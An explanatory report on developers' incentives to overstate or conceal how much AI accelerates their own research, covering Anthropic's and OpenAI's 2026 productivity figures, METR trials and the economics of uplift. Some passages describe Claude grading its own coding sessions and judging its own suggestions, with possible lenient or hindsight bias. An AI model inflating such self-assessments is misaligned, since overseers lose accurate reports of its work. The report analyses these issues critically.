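# Developer incentives to overstate or conceal AI research acceleration

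## What research acceleration means and who gains from overstating or hiding it

AI research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up the development of better AI. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, want to automate their own research and say that AI already does a good part of it. According to statements collected in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and AI generates half of the new code at Google.

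If each generation of models helps build the next, progress could become self-reinforcing. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model to its successors, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. A company can therefore announce or deny recursive self-improvement without saying anything false.

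The size of the acceleration affects what AI companies are worth, what rules they face and how long everyone else has to prepare. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. They have incentives both to overstate acceleration (presenting it as greater than their own evidence supports) and to conceal it (withholding or understating acceleration they have evidence for).

### From an idea to a finished model

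A new model starts as a collection of research ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better mix of training data. Researchers write code to test each idea in a small experiment, study the results, and keep what works for the long final training run that produces the model. Chan and colleagues examined what AI contributes to each stage. It contributes most to programming, through coding agents that write, run and debug code with little supervision. AI also generates training data and finds patterns in results. There is less evidence on how well it chooses ideas, though in one early experiment AI predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI can keep a large training run going when failures occur.

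*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. An AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still takes hours or days to run.

### Four quantities that public claims run together

The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of speed, because AI makes code easier to produce and people then ask for more of it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code might still be less than twice as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, describes colleagues using AI for work nobody would have done by hand, such as diagramming every dependency in a project or redoing all of a project's statistics for a single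 sanity check.

Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out several readings of this term also. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times. On a strong reading, the company would do just as well without the AI if every employee did four hours' work in each hour. On a weak reading, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The weak reading implies a smaller benefit, because without AI the staff would have skipped many of those tasks. Redwood guessed that uplift on the strong reading was about 1.55 times.

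The speed of algorithmic progress is how fast research reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues gathered estimates for the whole process of making a model, which range from about 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. An older estimate, for the first phase of training alone, is threefold. Here, "twice as fast" means that the same gains compound in half the time, so efficiency that used to triple in a year would grow ninefold.

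The rate of capability progress is how fast a developer's best models improve on a fixed scale, whether from better algorithms, bigger training runs or anything else. Anthropic's safety policy places more requirements on the company when AI-driven speedup reaches an "acceleration threshold", which Anthropic ties to a doubling of this rate. However, measuring the rate does not establish what caused it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's rate had roughly doubled in a year. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Tadepalli (2026) disagreed in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in research compute is considered.

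### Why a large uplift gives a small speedup

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster, the coding takes 5 hours and the project takes 65. The speedup is 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.54. Even if the coding took no time, the speedup would be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

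Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Kwa drops that assumption, since people who can code faster will use code in place of slower work. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model in which inputs multiply and each can partly replace another. If coding becomes 8 times faster, the uplift equals 8 raised to the power of the coding share. A 40% share gives an uplift of 2.3; Kwa assumed 50% and got 2.8. Amdahl's law is the extreme case of his more general formula, in which no substitution is possible.

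Kwa argues that the other work of Anthropic's staff is not a strict bottleneck. They reportedly merged 8 times as much code per day as they once did, and would have had no use for so much if it were. The argument is weaker if a good part of that code is padding. Kwa allows for this because, in an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate is rough.

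Progress also depends on more than labour. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimated each step from faster researchers to faster overall progress. She worked backwards, assuming that AI had doubled overall progress and asking how much faster it must have made the researchers.

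In Cotra's model, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Faster AI research speeds up only algorithmic progress, which must therefore make up for compute that grows no faster than before. If algorithms supply two-thirds of ordinary progress, as in Redwood's figures, they must advance 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. Cotra estimates that they must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

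Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model in which the two matter equally. If experiment compute is held fixed, progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute made up for this. At twice the pace, the work required rises faster but hiring does not, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new speed, and after several months it must be larger than the contribution that started the doubling. Cotra calls the number very uncertain. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but they are judging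 their own productivity, so the match adds little support for her estimate.

How much extra labour speeds up algorithmic progress depends heavily on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a general formula that includes this elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in Cotra's case. If the elasticity is one half and the weights stay equal, unlimited labour could at most double algorithmic progress, which is less than the factor of 2.5 in the calculation above. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate the elasticity from data was inconclusive.

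Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research calculated about 5.3, before any allowance for ideas getting harder, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which would mean 40 if the starting point is the survey figure of 4. The choice of conversion can therefore matter as much as the measured uplift. A company with a true uplift of 10 would have more than doubled its progress by Redwood's calculation but would fall far short of doubling it by Anthropic's.

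### Who hears the claim

Developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, so a credible story of accelerating research can greatly help them raise money. They also sell coding agents, and their own researchers' use of those agents is good advertising for the product. Recruits presumably prefer to join the leading developer, although some who fear the technology will stay away.

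Disclosing research acceleration to other audiences can harm a developer. Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same facts can also count against a developer under safety thresholds, and whether a company has crossed one can be a matter of judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Developers may also fear a public reaction, and Cunningham and colleagues cite local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three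 months of 2026.

| Audience | Likely response to "we are accelerating" | What the response rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Supply more money at a higher valuation | Overstatement |
| Recruits | Join the apparent leader, or avoid it out of worry | Mostly overstatement |
| Customers | Buy the tools that the company's researchers use | Overstatement |
| Rivals | Copy the methods and spend more to keep up | Concealment, above all of methods |
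| Regulators | Demand reports, tests and safeguards | Concealment |
| Governments | Support the company as a national asset, or restrict it as a security risk | Either |
| The public | Worry about jobs and safety, and press for a slowdown | Mostly concealment |

The pattern has exceptions. A company that wants strict rules for its whole industry may gain by alarming regulators, and a company that is about to trigger its own safety policy may scare investors.

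No developer can speak to only one of these audiences. In its autumn 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. An investor can read that as momentum, and a regulator can read it as a sign that a duty is about to begin. METR's technical assessment also reached different audiences quickly. On the day it came out, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling to general readers. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues cited the same finding as their biggest reason for expecting automated AI researchers in 2027, and because of that prospect they called for a pause or a substantial slowing of development.

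A company can still choose which measure it reports and where. Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in code in an essay for a wide readership. In a technical document on Mythos Preview, it wrote that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall progress. Both statements can be true because the volume of code and the rate of capability progress are different measures.

### Lies, flattering measures, omissions and mistakes

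A company that knowingly gives a false figure is lying, but it can also mislead with a correct figure by choosing a flattering measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No share can exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, but the growth factor alone does not show whether it ended at 2% or 80%. A flattering measure is less misleading when the company also states its weakness, as Anthropic did when it called its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

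Omission leaves a true but incomplete account. Redaction is its most visible form. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's findings depended on the cuts, so readers at least know that something is missing. Readers get no such warning when a company never mentions a result. The motive may be ordinary commercial secrecy, since a firm that hides a training method from its competitors also hides it from regulators and the public, whether or not it means to.

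Honest error is also common in this field. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. Errors can also understate the speedup. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed much of the work on which AI probably helped most.

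Incentives are especially weak evidence of misconduct here because they point in opposite directions. A company might report a high figure for research acceleration to impress investors, report a low one to avoid regulation, or say nothing to keep secrets from rivals, so motive alone can explain any statement after the fact. Formal models of disclosure can help outsiders decide how far to discount an interested party's claims, but a charge of overstatement or concealment requires evidence that what a company published differed from what its own staff knew at the time. Outsiders can rarely check this. Cunningham and colleagues listed facts that developers could feasibly publish, including the share of technical advances that AI produces and the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. They found no public data on the share of spending.

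## Anthropic's June 2026 figures on how much of its work Claude does

Anthropic published some internal data of this kind on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, wrote the essay for the Anthropic Institute, an in-house group that studies AI's effects on society. They argue that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work and that the trend points towards recursive self-improvement, although they write that "we are not there yet". Their case rests mainly on five figures, which measure quite different things.

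### Lines of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Its share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines that reached production and that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders had earlier given a figure of 90% or more, which also included scripts and experimental code. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark call the 80% figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. These figures measure who typed the code, so the time engineers spend deciding what a change should do and checking Claude's version doesn't add to the human share.

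Favaro and Clark also write, in the body of the essay, that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in the introduction they give the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The multiple can't be exactly 8 for both baselines, because output had already begun to climb in 2025. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of that year. Including 2025 in the baseline would therefore lower the multiple to between 6 and 8, if each quarter has equal weight.

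Anthropic conceded that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity but did not estimate by how much. Kwa did, and his central estimate is that coding agents alone made the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. His result hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work, which is unusual for a model of this type. If coding is a poor replacement, researchers with faster tools move their time to other work, so total code can grow eightfold only if each hour of coding yields far more than 8 times as much. If coding is a good replacement, they spend more hours on it, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI:

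| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In these rows, each line of code is valued the same as before. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa's range falls to about 2.3 to 2.7. If Claude also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, and the models since then do not seem to him much wordier, yet output per person has risen from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8 times the baseline.

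### The staff poll

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The estimate was thus meant to exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy.

When the figure first appeared in April, Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question or how long people had spent answering it. Redwood suspected that employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR describes the survey as a poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so respondents may have answered quickly.

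Favaro and Clark accept much of this in a footnote. They write that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the subtleties of the question, and they cite METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. They expect that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4, but still find it plausible that a significant part of the technical staff was doing its core work several times faster.

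### Experiments and next steps

Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

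The result is timed, so this is the hardest of the five figures to dispute, but it is easy to misread. Favaro and Clark warn in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be taken as a speedup of real training. They also do not say how far a person would get with more time.

The evidence is weaker on a different skill, choosing what to do next. From Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred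 the model's proposal 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this sample was selected for moments when the researcher's move went wrong. Almost any sensible alternative has a good chance against such a move. In the last footnote, they report the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be as poor as those in the first sample for the model to win half of all comparisons.

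Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the Claude judge was biased, and the result rules out a blanket preference for Claude's suggestions. The judge could still have been biased by hindsight, because it had each session's outcome. It may have rated researchers lower when sessions went badly and higher when they went well, with little regard for Claude's alternative. Hindsight cannot easily explain the rise from 51% to 64%, since both models were tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points.

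Claude also graded its own coding sessions. It rated 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks as successes in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Users who check Claude's work less will also correct it less, so growing trust in Claude could raise this rate even if the quality of its work did not improve.

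The most impressive result in the essay comes from a research project Anthropic published in April. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Current AI is unusually well suited to problems with a clear score, and much of a research company's work has no such score.

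### The charge of "doom marketing"

Anthropic published the essay on June 4, three days after announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). On May 28, it had announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers wondered whether the essay was a way to stir up hype before the offering.

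Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Ghaffary and Curran, 2026). The phrase means advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. Several people have made related charges under their own names, but their charges differ.

Some think the claims about the technology are inflated. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the evidence about code showed a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". The magazine also quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who had written that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do. A few weeks before the essay, the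 linguist Emily Bender had complained more broadly about AI companies' "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", which she said draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

Others doubt that the warning is sincere. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticizing AI hype, as saying that Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". He thought the purpose was to address the public backlash against AI. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and "morally indefensible".

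David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. The Star reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Anthropic rejects Sacks's account.

Only the first of these complaints is about overstating research acceleration. A company can advertise with accurate figures. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the essay was mainly strategic marketing but that the productivity gains were "likely to be legitimate".

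### The replies

Clark denies that the company is marketing. He told Ghaffary and Curran that it speaks out because "the world needs to know the truth about what's happening". The essay's footnotes give him some support, since a company that wanted only to impress investors had no need to publish the 20% result or to warn readers against the 52-fold figure. But the eightfold rise appears in the introduction, and its caveat comes only much later. Nolan and Scientific American both repeated the figure without the caveat.

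Favaro and Clark also write that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. They expect Anthropic would do so if other leading developers did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. A company that cared only about growth would have little reason to raise the subject, but the offer requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals agree, and nobody yet has the means to verify such a pause. Nolan adds that in February the company dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

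Regulation could be expensive for Anthropic. Clark told BBC News that the world would eventually need new regulations to be confident in these systems. Ghaffary and Curran report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said authorities should be able to test models and block the release of unsafe ones. This power would first affect the companies with the most capable models, and Anthropic, with sales running at $47 billion a year, would have a lot to lose from a blocked release. Sacks would answer that complying would hurt smaller rivals more. That is possible, but Anthropic would be taking a risk if it sought an advantage through a rule that lets a government block its best product.

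Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued that AI companies can hardly avoid suspicion whatever they publish. Many people see little change in their own lives when companies call today's AI transformative, and people ask why companies are racing to build future AI when they warn about it.

### What the dates can prove

The institute's plan to publish such data predates the funding announcement. On May 7, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the institute had promised to release more detailed information on how AI tools had sped up Anthropic's work. This does not rule out a financial motive, since a $65 billion funding round takes more than three weeks to arrange and the company's leaders presumably knew in early May that one was coming. Axios at the time called the institute's research agenda "a positioning play." The essay appeared after investors in the May round had committed their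 money, but before buyers in the coming share offering had done so.

The essay's timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive, because even a sincere essay published on almost any date that spring would have fallen close to a financing or a product launch. Anthropic had completed its previous funding round in February, and both it and OpenAI were releasing new models every four to six weeks. The essay also contains data from May, so it could not have appeared much earlier in this form.

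OpenAI, which had also filed to go public by then, published a similar warning on June 8. The companies would issue similar warnings if they shared a sales tactic, but also if they were seeing the same thing in their laboratories.

Anthropic described Claude's research ability differently to different audiences. In their essay, Favaro and Clark called Claude "superhuman" at speeding up steps within a clearly defined experiment, based on the older Mythos Preview's results. In a technical safety document released the same month, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5, as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at automated AI research. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the safety document covers a whole job and the essay covers a narrow part of it. But someone who read only the essay would get a much stronger impression of Claude than someone who read only the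 safety document.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

A company can also publish an inflated figure because its staff sincerely believe it. The clearest evidence that skilled people make this mistake dates from early 2025, when AI models were much weaker. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR.

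They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their large, mature open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code each. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long they took. When they used AI, they worked mainly in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

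The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. When they could use AI, the developers also wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, so counting lines of code would have shown a productivity gain even though the work took longer.

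Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects well, so AI had less to add, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Newer tools soon changed the result. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

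METR thinks these estimates are likely lower bounds because developers held back some tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were like those, including them would raise the average only modestly, but the speedup on them may have been larger. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

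METR has relied on other methods for 2026, including a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, a period in which the first trial measured a slowdown, although the trial involved different people doing different work.

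METR (2026) also used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed the tasks they gave Claude Code in January 2026 between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. The researcher who did the analysis considered this a soft upper limit and believed the true gain was substantially lower. Some large gains are still visible to outsiders. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

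### Why sincere staff overestimate

Part of the error comes from confusing speed with value. Suppose a chart would take 25 hours to make by hand but takes one hour with AI. It is now worth making even if it is only as useful as one hour of ordinary work. The person who makes it can truthfully report saving 24 hours, but the company is no better off than if they had spent the hour on something else. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were counting this way. The March poll's condition about projects they would have worked on regardless should have prevented this, but people who answer a poll quickly may not apply it.

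People also forget what work was like without AI. One Anthropic employee quoted in the essay had not personally written any code for about five months, and would have to guess how long a task now takes by hand. Working with AI may also seem to take less time than it does because it can feel easier. In screen recordings from METR's first trial, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing output, waiting or doing nothing. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort.

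Expectations may also affect these guesses. Anthropic's employees may guess high because they build and sell Claude and work among colleagues who expect a lot from it, whereas METR's employees may have guessed low with the first trial in mind.

The first trial gives a rough idea of the size of the error. The developers thought they had needed 80% of the usual time but had needed 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting Anthropic's poll for the same error would reduce the estimate from 4 to about 2.7, close to what Kwa inferred from the volume of code. Nobody knows whether an error measured with the tools of early 2025 applies to Mythos Preview. If Redwood's guess of 1.55 is right, Anthropic's staff overstated their gain by a factor of about 2.6.

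## OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, three months after Anthropic's essay, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, its own account of how AI speeds up its research. Much of the data resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI also declared that it had met a goal it had announced in advance, to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026. A claim to have met a goal with a deadline is normally harder to inflate than a figure chosen afterwards, because everyone can see when the goal is missed. OpenAI's goal had a deadline, but press coverage from the time mentions no test for whether the company had met it.

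### The wording in 2025 and in 2026

Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal in a livestream on October 28, 2025. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, on the same day (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* (Shah, 2025) reported that the new structure gave the company new ways to raise capital. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for its $1.4 trillion computing plan, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported together with the goal. The shared date is only weak evidence of a financial motive, because the livestream covered many subjects and the promise would have appealed to investors on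 any day.

Altman called the goal "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information reported that Pachocki predicted systems that could do AI research at the level of a research intern. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, a written summary of the livestream, describes the intern as "significantly accelerating researchers' work through massive computation". The next goal, for March 2028, was a fully automated researcher that could complete large projects independently.

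In September 2026, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had kept the name and the deadline but changed the condition. According to the summary of the livestream, the intern was supposed to make OpenAI's researchers significantly faster. The 2026 definition instead specifies a type of task, so a system could meet it without making anyone much faster.

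OpenAI supplied the definition of an automated research intern when it announced that it had built one. There seems to have been no earlier test that it could have replaced with an easier one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out how much the qualifiers matter: the tasks are well defined, a person is steering, and the work takes days rather than months. Human interns also work under direction, but many spend a whole summer on a question that nobody has answered, so the definition covers less than the word "intern" suggests. However, "a few days" is more specific than the 2025 descriptions, and outsiders could in principle check it.

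### A company that grades its own work

Gear Live mainly objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. A company that writes the definition last can fit it to what its system already does, and can leave out a required success rate. OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements" but did not say how often a system must succeed to count as an intern. A system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten.

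OpenAI had reasons to declare success on time. It had filed to go public, and missing a well-known deadline would have been embarrassing. Some of its staff also seem to have believed the claim before the company made it. Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model, over a human intern for most tasks. He said this at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting young researchers, who had little reason to welcome the comparison.

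An episode in July shows how such claims can turn out to be smaller than they first appear. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, had autonomously post-trained a smaller one called Luna. Post-training is the later phase of training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that Sol had received a brief prompt, chosen training settings and chips, and run the post-training script. The Decoder later added an update in which an OpenAI employee explained what Sol had not come up with itself.

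Outside testing has not settled whether the claim is true. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. One way of handling the data gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but an intern does not have to do that. OpenAI had written in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model fell short of the "High" threshold for self-improvement in the company's safety policy.

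### Inputs, activity and results

OpenAI's evidence is easier to judge when its measures are sorted by how close they are to research progress, from inputs (the resources that go into research) to activity (what researchers and agents do with those resources) to results (whether the work succeeds).

| Kind of measure | What OpenAI reported for 2026 | What else could raise the figure |
|---|---|---|
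| Input | The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000 | Higher prices, wasteful use |
| Input | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour | Slow agents, failed runs |
| Activity | Researchers contributed code faster | Wordier code |
| Activity | Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025 | More computing power, smaller experiments |
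| Result | Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them | Easier tasks, a lenient judge |
| Result | Researchers asked other teams for technical help less often | Requests moving to other channels, though OpenAI knew of no such shift |

The dollar figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they measure use rather than what the company spent. The median was $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fitted trends to the data and found about the same pace. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile also means that heavy users account for much of the total.

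An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each generates 3.1 agent-workdays, whether the agents solve the problem or make no progress. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the number of agent-workdays would halve.

Experiments are closer to the substance of research, but OpenAI's available computing power also grew significantly over the period. If computing power per researcher doubles and the average experiment stays the same size, researchers can run twice as many experiments without any help from agents. OpenAI acknowledges the growth in computing power and notes that the rise in experiments was correlated with use of Codex, its coding agent.

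OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using a classification from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they did more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of their work.

The success rates are the most direct evidence for the intern claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and grouped the tasks by the time a person would probably need. The data came from a random 2% of conversations between January and July, according to a discussion of *Research acceleration* on the forum LessWrong. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open research questions are more likely than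 bug fixes to have uncertain outcomes, so the exclusion probably favours the work that agents do best.

Over the last six months of the data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% alone. Any intervention counted, whether it was a one-line reminder or a complete change of approach. Intervention is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. Task length is a bigger problem for the claim, because OpenAI discusses success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day, while its definition extends to a few days.

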